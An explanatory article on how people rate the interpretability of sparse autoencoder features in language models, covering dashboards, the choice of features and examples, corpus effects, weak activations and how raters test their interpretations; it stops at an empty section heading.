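# How people rate the interpretability of sparse autoencoder features from top-activating examples

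## What raters see and what they are asked to judge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few active units in a very large set. Each unit, together with its direction in the larger model's activity, is called a feature. Researchers hope that individual features have meanings a person can state, such as "text in Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". To find out, they commonly show people, called raters, the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and ask whether those inputs have something describable in common. A rater's written description is called an interpretation. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, looking at such inputs is still the standard way to characterise a feature.

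### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model holds a list of numbers. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. It also cites an earlier example from the image model Inception v1, in which one neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit that fires for only one meaning is called monosemantic.

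One likely cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once, because their combinations then seldom interfere.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives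 a lower loss, so training favours it.

An SAE replaces the neurons with learned combinations of them. Write *x* for the list of numbers at one token. The encoder turns *x* into feature activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

It multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero, which is all that ReLU does. The *i*-th number in *f(x)* is the activation of feature *i*: how strongly that feature fires on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the original list:

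$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to the activations.

Few features are active at once because training penalises activation. The basic SAE is trained to minimise the squared error between *x* and its reconstruction plus a constant λ times the sum of all the activations. A feature therefore stays active on a token only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A higher λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some later designs achieve sparsity differently. For example, in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) set to zero any encoder output below a learned threshold and penalise the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

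As a result, very few features are active on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest SAE.

Features found this way can be much more specific than neurons. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fired. The neuron most correlated with that feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. But the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not whether a feature is meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey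 of 138 studies, notes that researchers therefore have to validate any proposed interpretation separately, and they use raters to help do this.

### The dashboard

To find a feature's top-activating examples, researchers run a large sample of text through the model and the SAE, record the feature's activation at every token, and keep the passages with the highest activations. Templeton and colleagues drew their illustrations from the top 20 passages for each feature and coloured every token on a scale from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest). The passages for one feature included a passing mention of a huge park beside the Golden Gate Bridge and a traveller's remark about having to leave to see the bridge before sunset. They chose that feature because it was easy to interpret, and most raters face harder ones.

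The surrounding text matters as much as the highlighted token. In one large SAE, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context, such as physics or mathematics. These features would all look the same to a rater who saw only the highlighted tokens.

Raters usually see the examples on a dashboard, a page that gathers the evidence about one feature. Anthropic published the design that most others follow. Callum McDougall reproduced it in a software library. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* describes how Neuronpedia, a public website, built on that library to host dashboards for other people's SAEs.

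The Neuronpedia page for feature 1830 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, starts with two short explanations written by other language models, one of which is "words related to dashboards". A rater meant to judge the feature independently would have to work without these explanations. Below them are details of the SAE and of the text sample, which consists of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from a public collection of web pages.

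Raters next see two lists of logit effects, the tokens that the feature directly makes less or more likely to come next. The software computes these effects by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights. Feature 1830 most promotes "boards", "board" and "dash", as one would expect if it fires partway through the word "dashboards" and helps to complete it. It most suppresses fragments such as "psons" and "zzo", which have no evident theme.

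The activation density is shown next. It is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, here 0.013%. In a sample of that size, this is about 400 tokens, so someone who reads twenty top-activating examples sees perhaps a twentieth of the firings. The examples are in a panel at the bottom of the page.

The same panels can be much less helpful. On Neuronpedia's page for a feature of Gemma 3 27B, a larger and more recent Google model, the model-written explanation is "levels of impact, difficulty, value", and the most promoted tokens include "to", a slash and a comma. Raters then have to rely almost entirely on the examples, which can also mislead. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who reads only the examples with the strongest activations. Neuronpedia's developers give the same worry as their reason for letting users test whether a feature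 fires on new text.

In a rating study, the page that shows a feature's activations also includes a form for the rater to fill in. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), raters first saw the tokens on which the feature fired most strongly, then the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the feature off. Next came passages with the firing tokens in darker or lighter blue. Below these, raters described the feature and rated its interpretability and semantic complexity, each from 0 to 100.

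In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the two raters, both co-authors of the paper, saw the top 20 examples, the logit effects, a random sample of weaker firings, and which earlier tokens had contributed most to each firing. Two studies that both report "human interpretability ratings" may have shown their raters quite different evidence.

### Explainability and internal consistency

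The word "interpretable" covers two judgments. Explainability is whether the rater can say what the feature responds to, and how confidently. Internal consistency is how well the examples on the dashboard fit that explanation. Features that rate high on one usually rate high on the other, but they don't have to.

Suppose a rater sees ten examples for each feature. For one feature, six examples highlight phrases like "within thirty days of service" in contracts and court papers, and the rater confidently writes "a legal deadline." The other four are a recipe, a football report, a line of code and a birthday greeting, all unrelated to deadlines. This feature has high explainability, and its internal consistency is six out of ten.

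For the other feature, all ten examples highlight a word in a conversation just after a speaker concedes a point and just before they take some of it back. The rater sees at once that the examples are alike and would recognise another, but cannot say what they have in common. "Polite words" is wrong and "arguments" is too broad, so the rater leaves the description box empty.

These are different problems. The deadline feature may be polysemantic, or the rater may have settled on the pattern in most of the examples and missed a wider one that covers all ten. With the conversation feature, the rater more likely lacks the words to describe the pattern, and a linguist might fill in the box without trouble. A single score out of 100 could easily be the same for both features.

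Raters need an interpretation before they can judge whether examples are consistent with it. The 2023 Anthropic rubric has separate lines for confidence and consistency, but it measures consistency against the interpretation the rater has just written, so a rater who writes none cannot score it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for generating feature explanations, avoids this problem by instructing a model judge (a language model that does the rater's job) to compare the highlighted spans with one another and score their consistency from 1 to 5. The judge separately scores whether a given explanation is one clear and specific account of the pattern. Under this scheme, the conversation feature could score well on consistency even with a poor explanation.

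Studies with human raters have mostly separated these judgements less finely. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters decided whether there was an explanation of the feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples". This tests explainability, and the deadline feature might well pass. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether a feature was mostly monosemantic, with the answers "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", and asked for a short explanation where one applied. This wording is closer to a test of consistency, and the deadline feature would probably get a "Maybe" at best.

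The raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* nominally looked for a clear explanation, but the standard they describe is a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the weaker ones, which requires both judgments. They also expected to miss some abstract features that are hard to spot on a dashboard, and the conversation feature would be one of those. So the percentages of "interpretable" features from these studies would not be directly comparable even if the SAEs and raters were the same.

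For features, "internal consistency" refers to whether the ten examples on a dashboard fit a single interpretation. The term has a different meaning in psychological testing, where Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, define it as the extent to which all the items in a test measure the same concept. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the items correlate more closely. One could calculate alpha for a feature rubric by treating its lines as the items and the rated features as the test takers. A high value would mean that scores on the lines tend to rise and fall together, but it would not show whether the examples on any one dashboard fit a single interpretation.

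### Why people became the reference standard

Researchers came to rely on human judgment largely because they lacked a better measure. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE was working. They tried a measure based on the total information in the SAE and its data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed to them. When they evaluated their features in 2023, they wrote that "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment".

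The reasoning is sensible, since the aim was features that people can understand, but it is a little circular as evidence. They discarded the information measure partly because it disagreed with their own impressions, which no outside standard had shown to be right. The following year, Rajamanoharan and colleagues still described assessing feature quality as an open research question. Researchers have since given raters tasks with right answers, such as picking out an example that does not belong. Lamsiyah and colleagues now treat a feature description as a hypothesis and class a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence for it.

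How useful a rating is depends on decisions that researchers mostly make before any rater sees a dashboard. They choose which features to rate, which text and which part of the activation range to draw examples from, who the raters are, what to hide from them, and how many should score the same feature. Each rater reads the examples, tries to interpret the feature, and scores it using a rubric. The researchers then measure how far the scores agree beyond chance, and may also check them against tasks with right answers or against model judges. A mistake at any of these steps carries through to what the researchers conclude about the model from a high rating.

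## Choosing the features and the examples

Researchers running a rating study pick perhaps a hundred of an SAE's thousands or millions of features. For each feature, they then choose which ten or twenty of its many activating inputs to show the raters. Either choice can change the average rating a lot, even if the SAE and the raters stay the same.

### Which features to rate

Rating by hand is slow, so samples are small. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for finding faulty feature explanations, says that SAEs typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features and that manual inspections typically cover around a hundred. A hundred can be enough to estimate the share of features that are interpretable. If half of an SAE's features are interpretable, a random sample of 100 will usually give a figure between 40% and 60%, however large the SAE is. That margin applies only to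 random samples, and raters can learn little from a hundred features about a kind of feature that makes up one in a thousand.

In practice, a "random" sample of features excludes those that never fire or fire too seldom to rate. Of the 4,096 features in the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were dead, meaning that they fired on none of 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million and looked odd in other ways. The researchers left out both groups, about 11% of the SAE. This is reasonable, since there is little or nothing to show a rater, but the resulting percentages describe only the remaining features. If raters found 70% of those interpretable, that would be 62% of the SAE as trained. In a comparison of two SAEs, the one with more dead features could come out ahead only because those features aren't counted as failures.

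Whether a feature looks dead depends on how much text researchers run through the model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* counted a feature as alive if it fired at least once in a batch of 512 tokens, and 12% to 45% of features passed, depending on the SAE. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would usually fail that test, but a larger sample would contain plenty of examples of it. Even in Neuronpedia's sample for GPT-2 Small, which has about 3.1 million tokens, a feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire only about three times, too few to fill a list of twenty examples.

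A uniform random sample also weights all live features equally, so a feature that fires on one token in 100 counts as much as one that fires on one token in 500,000. The share of features that people can interpret may therefore differ a lot from the share of the SAE's activity that they can interpret. To estimate the share of activity, researchers could pick random tokens and rate the features that are active on them.

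The choice of layer also affects the results. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, automatically scored descriptions of twenty units from each of an early, a middle and a late layer in four language models. In most of the models, the scores were highest in the middle layer. A study that samples only a middle layer could therefore overstate how interpretable the whole model is.

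Some researchers want to know about the features that matter for a task, and pick those. *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives the clearest view of what this does to the ratings. The researchers used SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and looked for the features with the largest effect on two tasks. One task was subject–verb agreement: after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". To measure a feature's effect, one runs the model on this sentence and on a version that starts with "The athletes". One then runs the first sentence again, but gives the feature the activation it had in the second, and records how far the preference between the verbs moves:

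$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{clean} \mid a = a_{patch}) - m(x_{clean})$$

Here *m* is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs, *a* is the feature's activation, and *a_patch* is its activation on the altered sentence. Measuring each feature's effect separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. The other task, Bias in Bios, was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a nurse or a professor. For this task, they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero.

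The researchers took the 30 features with the largest effect on each task and picked neurons in the same way. Raters then scored the interpretability of these features and neurons, along with some random units, from 0 to 100.

| How the researchers chose the units | Mean rating, features | Mean rating, neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 | 20.2 |
| Largest effect on subject–verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
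| Largest effect on Bias in Bios | 81.5 | 36.0 | 45.5 |

Selection raised the ratings of features by up to 29 points and hardly changed those of neurons, so the apparent advantage of features more than doubles between the first row and the last. Features were rated higher than neurons in all three rows, but quoting only the last would give a very generous picture of the SAE.

The task probably explains part of the increase. Many of the features that mattered for Bias in Bios detected gendered pronouns or names, and such features are among the easiest to describe. The researchers had good reason to study them, because they wanted a person to find the features concerned with gender and switch them off. The relevant score is 81.5 for that purpose and 52.8 for the SAE as a whole. The paper does not report the number of random units, the number of raters or the spread of the scores, so readers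 cannot tell how much of the smaller gap, between 52.8 and 62.3, is due to chance.

Kim and colleagues choose features so that they can sort all 16,384 features of one SAE into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy activation" while people label only a few. Their software first groups similar features and suggests the most typical one from each group. A classifier learns from the labels, and the software then suggests the features whose classifications are least certain, and finally those that several classifiers label differently. People therefore label the features that help the classifier most, but these are unusually hard, so the share of bad ones among them would be a poor estimate of the share in the whole SAE.

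### Which examples to show

The simplest choice is the top *k* examples, usually 10 or 20. If the feature has a clear meaning, it will be most obvious in these examples. Because top examples can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic, Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 bands of equal width and sampled evenly from the bands.

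Other researchers use quantiles, which are groups with equal numbers of firings. Kim and colleagues rank a feature's examples by activation, cut the ranking into quarters and take five examples from each. Researchers can also sample firings at random, regardless of strength.

Sampling by intervals and sampling by quantiles can show raters very different examples, because most firings of a typical feature are weak. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens, with 90% of the firings in the lowest of 11 intervals, and a rater's interpretation fits 40% of the firings in that interval and 95% of those in each higher interval. The table gives the average number of weak firings (those in the lowest interval) a rater would see, and the average consistency.

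| Examples shown | Weak firings | Stronger firings | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Two from each of 11 intervals | 2 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Five from each quarter of the ranking | 18 | 2 | 0.455 |
| Twenty random firings | 18 | 2 | 0.455 |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The consistency of 0.95 covers only the top 20 examples, which are 0.2% of the firings. The plain mean over the intervals, (0.40 + 10 × 0.95) / 11 = 0.90, measures how well the interpretation holds at different strengths, counting each strength equally. Weighting the intervals by their firings gives 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.455, which is the feature's precision, the chance that the interpretation fits when the feature fires.

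If an engineer uses this feature as an alarm for a topic and lets any firing set it off, more than half of the alarms will be false. The engineer would have had little reason to expect this from the top 20 examples or the mean over intervals. If the engineer ignores firings in the lowest interval, only 5% of the alarms will be false, but the alarm will miss the 3,600 weak firings that did fit.

Weighting each firing by its activation gives a figure in between. Suppose the maximum activation is 11, so each interval is one unit wide, and firings average the midpoint of their intervals, with the 1,000 stronger ones spread evenly over the upper ten. The weak firings then total 9,000 × 0.5 = 4,500 units of activation, and the stronger ones total 1,000 × 6 = 6,000. The weighted consistency is (4,500 × 0.40 + 6,000 × 0.95) / 10,500, or about 0.71. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of weighting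 for their Arabic-script feature. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script when the feature was barely active, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5, but most of its total activation came from Arabic script.

Researchers can also pick examples in one way and weight the results in another, as long as they know how many firings each interval contains. Suppose they rate ten examples from each of the 11 intervals, 110 in all, and weight each interval by its share of the firings. On average this gives the right precision, 0.455, but the ten examples from the lowest interval carry 90% of the weight, and the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is 0.14. Rating 20 random firings would give a smaller standard error, 0.11, for less than a fifth of the work. To estimate precision, researchers should therefore take most of their examples from the intervals that contain most of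 the firings.

However, a rater who sees 18 weak firings and two stronger ones may never find the pattern. The figures above assume that the rater already has an interpretation. A study can avoid this problem by showing the top examples first, so that the rater can form an interpretation, and then scoring that interpretation on firings drawn at random.

None of these schemes includes inputs on which the feature does not fire, so none can show what the feature misses or how specific an interpretation needs to be. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, included such inputs in a test for model judges. For each feature, it drew five firing examples from deciles (tenths) of the activation distribution and twenty random non-firing examples. The judge then had to say which examples should activate the feature under a given explanation. Random non-firing inputs are fairly easy to reject. Hardly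 any random web page mentions a legal deadline, so the vaguer interpretation "law" would do almost as well on this test as "legal deadlines".

Inputs that are close to the interpretation but don't make the feature fire are more useful. In random text examples, Bricken and colleagues found five places where their Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". A different feature fired in exactly those places. Someone who looked only at where the Arabic feature fired could not have noticed this.

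### Preparing the passages

Text from the web contains many copies of the same passage. If 12 of the top 20 examples are the same software licence, the rater has seen only nine different passages, and a consistency of 20 out of 20 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers should therefore merge the copies before they choose the examples. They should also report how many they merged, because the repeated passage may be what a feature detects. Bricken and colleagues found features that seemed to respond to specific long sequences of tokens, which the model may have memorised.

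Passages also differ in length. Neuronpedia's sample has 128 tokens per passage and Kopf and colleagues use 512, while the 2023 Anthropic study gave its model judge only nine at a time. A short passage can cut off context needed to identify the feature, such as the earlier mathematics that distinguishes one "the" feature from another. A long passage gives the rater more to read and more chances to find a pattern unrelated to the feature.

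The words after a highlighted token can also mislead. The language models in these studies process text from left to right, so an activation cannot depend on later text. Kopf and colleagues explain this in their instructions to the model that writes descriptions. Human raters need the same instruction because they see the whole passage and could easily base an interpretation on how a sentence ends.

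Highlighting affects which words raters notice. Kim and colleagues shade each token according to its activation and also outline word sequences that recur across examples. The outlines should make repeated words easier to spot, though they might draw attention away from a shared topic or tone. Kopf and colleagues bracket the tokens whose activation is above the 90th percentile within their passage. A per-passage cut-off like this makes the strongest tokens in a weakly activating passage look the same as those in a strongly activating one. Shading all of a feature's examples on one scale avoids this, but makes the weakest activations almost invisible.

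### The choice of text

The examples also depend on which collection of text, or corpus, the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were all questions about the meaning of a song. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters handling objects such as a briefcase or a walkie-talkie. Researchers who each searched a different one of these corpora could have confidently interpreted the same neuron in three different ways.

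To see how common this was, the researchers took four corpora totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three of the ten shared. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted combination of neurons), and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from but not which kind of set it was.

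Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 neuron sets but in only 14% of the 29 random sets, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. But the patterns changed with the corpus, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Random directions had patterns in 82% of their sets, about the same rate as neurons. A shared pattern in the top ten examples was therefore poor evidence that a neuron played a special role in detecting that pattern.

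Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so the top ten sentences are different neighbours in each corpus. Annotators' mistakes may have added to the effect.

SAE features should be less prone to this than BERT's neurons, since they are exactly zero on most inputs. If a corpus contains nothing that a feature responds to, there may be no examples to show. A milder version of the problem can still occur. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two corpora. In the rest, the strongest sentence from one corpus had a lower activation than all ten from the other. Raters who see only the weaker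 corpus are judging middling activations labeled "top". Researchers can guard against this by showing each example's activation next to the feature's maximum over all the text they have.

Another precaution is to use a mixed corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, using the Pile, a corpus made up of many smaller ones. The paper argues that this may avoid the illusion, since each set of top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile. It acknowledges that a neuron might reach its maximum only in one kind of text, in which case the top examples could all come from a single part. A dashboard could easily show raters how many parts the examples come from.

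### Features with several meanings

Even within one corpus, twenty examples may be too few to reveal all of a feature's meanings. If one meaning produces slightly higher activations than the others, its examples can fill the whole list. PRISM, a method from Kopf and colleagues, instead ranks 512-token passages by the unit's average activation, takes 1,000 spread over the top 1%, and sorts them into five clusters of similar text. A language model then describes each cluster using its 20 strongest passages.

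OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gave it several unrelated descriptions, including one about numbers and time periods and another about indefinite articles. Seven participants labelled the clusters for eight units and rated from 0 to 1 how well each unit's five labels fitted together. Their ratings agreed well with PRISM's own scores overall. For one polysemantic neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38.

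These results suggest that a wider sample can change how a unit is judged, but they do not isolate the effect of sampling. Sorting passages by similarity before anyone reads them makes each cluster look more coherent than the unit is, and it may split one broad meaning into five narrow ones. Kopf and colleagues also generated new texts to fit each description and measured how often these activated the unit more than random texts did, where chance would give 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for OpenAI's earlier method, which writes only one. Picking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage, though. When Kopf and colleagues swapped in descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65.

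A fairer comparison uses PRISM with a single cluster, which scored 0.75. That is still better than 0.64, but the two methods also used different language models to write the descriptions.

The results for SAE features were much weaker. The best of five scored 0.57 for SAEs on GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, no better than a competing method that also uses the unit's effects on output. One possible reason is that PRISM averages activations over 512 tokens. That suits neurons, which are active much of the time, but it dilutes the signal from an SAE feature that fires on only one or two tokens in a passage. The Gemma Scope features did have the most similar descriptions of all the units tested, as one would expect if they were closer to monosemantic.

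### Judging the whole range at lower cost

Researchers often use only top examples because rating more is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a much cheaper way to rate more examples. The study covers neurons in two image-recognition networks, so its results do not carry over directly to SAE features in language models, but its method could.

They score an explanation by the correlation between how strongly the neuron fires on an image and whether the image contains the concept that the explanation names:

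$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Here *a* is the activation and *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The bars mean that both are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The score falls if the neuron fires on images without the concept or doesn't fire on images with it. To calculate the score exactly, people would have to label every image, which costs about $600 for one explanation of one neuron on 50,000 images.

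Most images contribute little to the sum, because the concept is absent and the neuron barely activates. The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which means they show raters mainly the images that contribute most and then weight the results to correct for this. If an image was ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a uniform sample, it counts for a tenth as much. They cannot know in advance which images contain the concept, so they estimate this with SigLIP, an image-and-text model that takes little compute to run, and they pick a fifth of the images uniformly in case the estimates are poor. This cuts the number of images people need to label about 13-fold.

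The other saving comes from combining ratings with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote, which cuts the number of ratings needed per image about threefold. The two methods can disagree because crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time and most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images and two out of three raters say they see it. A majority vote would count it as present, but the probability that it is present is only about 15%, because so many images lack the concept that most images with two yes answers are ones where those two raters were mistaken. If all three say yes, the probability rises to 66%.

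Together, the two techniques reduce the cost about 40-fold. The researchers had 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations rated, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, for $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000. The best method for writing explanations, which was also the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because the newer methods rely on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes the explanations too specific.

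The low correlations are a reason for caution about explanations written from top examples, but their size depends on how the ratings are combined. For one of the two networks, the best method scored 0.10 when every image had the same 5% starting probability and 0.25 when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities. SigLIP also helped produce that method's explanations, which may have favoured the method. The methods' ranking changed less than their scores.

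Researchers could apply the idea to text features without SigLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried choosing images by activation alone, with a probability that rose with the square of the standardised activation, and this was still much better than uniform sampling. For an SAE feature, researchers could oversample inputs that activate it strongly, include some that activate it weakly or not at all, and reweight the results to represent the whole corpus.

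### Whether weak firings matter

*Beyond Top Activations* suggests in its supplement that methods based on top inputs might do better on SAE features, since these are more monosemantic, but it does not test this. The suggestion would hold only if a feature's weak activations mean the same as its strong ones, or matter little.

An SAE feature's weak firings often do not mean the same thing as its strong ones. A 2024 forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature", arguing that most of the feature's firings have nothing to do with the bridge. Another, *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, concludes from Anthropic's scores that one can trust a feature only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few firings reach. Templeton and colleagues had themselves reported that features become less specific as activation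 weakens. They suggested that a weak firing might reflect low confidence that a concept is present, or a related idea instead of a central case. If so, the weak firings are meaningful but need a broader interpretation than the strong ones.

Others see weak activations mostly as noise. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature may lie at a slight angle to the direction the model uses, so that unrelated inputs produce small activations. Weak activations also depend on the SAE's design. Anthropic's team ran a blind comparison of two SAE designs, described in a 2024 update in its Transformer Circuits Thread, and showed raters each feature's top examples and the first seven activation intervals. The team left out the lower intervals because the patterns of weak activations differed so much that raters could have told the two designs apart. This difference suggests that at least some weak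 activations reflect the SAE more than the language model.

The main argument for discounting weak activations is that they have small effects. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's direct effect on the next-token scores is close to proportional to its activation, so an activation at a tenth of the maximum has about a tenth of the effect. They therefore thought it most important to interpret strong activations correctly. They say that the same conclusion for models with many layers depends on conjecture and rough arguments.

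But the small effects of weak firings can add up, because later layers work on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which includes them. In the invented example, the lowest interval held 43% of the feature's total activation. If that feature were typical, about 270 features would be firing weakly on a token with 300 active features. An account based only on strong firings would leave them all out, even though some later computation might depend on several of them at once.

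Researchers can test how much this matters for a particular SAE by setting every activation below some level to zero, running the language model on what remains, and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token. If its predictions are only slightly worse, they have a good reason to rate only the stronger firings. Either way, they should report what share of the firings, and of the total activation, their examples came from.

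## Forming an interpretation

Some features are easy to interpret. Kim and colleagues give the example of one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which is plainly about spelling mistakes. More often, several descriptions fit the examples on the dashboard, and the rater has to choose between them.

### From examples to a description

Suppose a rater sees these eight passages, strongest first, with the firing token in bold:

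1. Simmer the sauce for twenty **minutes**
2. Let the dough rest for an **hour**
3. Chill the mixture for two **hours**
4. Leave the glue to dry for a **day**
5. Hold the reset button for ten **seconds**
6. Charge the battery for three **hours**
7. Keep the bandage on for two **days**
8. Hold the stretch for thirty **seconds**

The highlighted tokens are all units of time. The words around them are more informative. After reading three recipes, the rater might write "cooking times", but the passage about glue rules that out. Both the broad description "lengths of time" and the narrower "how long to do something, in instructions" fit all eight passages. If the broad one is right, the feature should also fire on "The war lasted six years".

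Eight top-activating examples that all show a length of time in an instruction are not strong evidence that the feature fires only in instructions. The feature may fire on every length of time and just fire most strongly in instructions. The examples would strongly support the narrow description if they were a random sample of the feature's firings. If one in five lengths of time in the corpus is part of an instruction, the probability that eight random firings of a feature for any length of time would all be in instructions is (1/5)⁸, or about one in 390,000.

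### Trying to break the description

The rater can learn more by running new text through the model. The most useful tests are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Simmer the sauce for twenty minutes" and "She simmered the sauce for twenty minutes". If the feature fires only on the instruction, the description "lengths of time" is too broad. The rater can use "Simmer the sauce in a heavy pan" to test whether the feature fires without a length of time. If the feature also fires on "You could simmer the sauce for twenty minutes", the rater should widen the narrow description to include advice.

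In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an AI agent that works in a similar way. It writes text that should make the feature fire, text that should not, matched pairs, and edge cases meant to disprove its current description. One feature seemed to be about video, but after trying sentences about music videos, the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

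Logit effects can also help. If the invented feature promotes "before" and "then", this supports the description about instructions, whereas "ago" and "later" would be more natural after lengths of time in a story. For some features the logit effects are the main evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and judged that seven were better described by the tokens they predict than by the text they fire on. A rater who looked only at the highlighted tokens of such a feature could spend a long time searching for a meaning that isn't there.

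*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, contains a good example of the whole procedure. One feature in a two-layer language model fires on a token if "board" followed the same token earlier in the passage. For example, it fires on "black" if "blackboard" came earlier. The token it promotes most is "board". The researchers concluded that the feature predicts "board" by copying an earlier pair of tokens, a behaviour known as induction.

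They then tested two broader descriptions. If the feature detected any repeated pair, it should fire throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it fired only where "board" came next. If it detected any place where the model predicts "board", it should fire at the end of "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". It did not fire there until they added a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

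Finally, they searched a million tokens for places where their description wrongly predicted that the feature would fire, and found 68. They read all of them and decided that "board" was clearly not the next token there, often because a stronger repetition pointed to a different one. That is a sensible reason to narrow the description, but a rater who likes a description can find this kind of excuse too easily.

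If testing keeps producing exceptions, the rater may have to record two meanings or give up. A more detailed description isn't always more useful. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to describe 27 features and gave them time to test prompts and amplify the features. A language model then used each description to predict which passages would make the feature fire. Its predictions were right 58% of the time with the researchers' descriptions and 85% of the time with those from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing features automatically.

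For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The researchers' description also covered "thus far" and "to date" but scored 59%. Since it includes everything in Delphi's description, it probably scored low because the model applied the complicated description poorly. A human reader might apply it better, but the study did not test this.

### How Kissane and colleagues rated features

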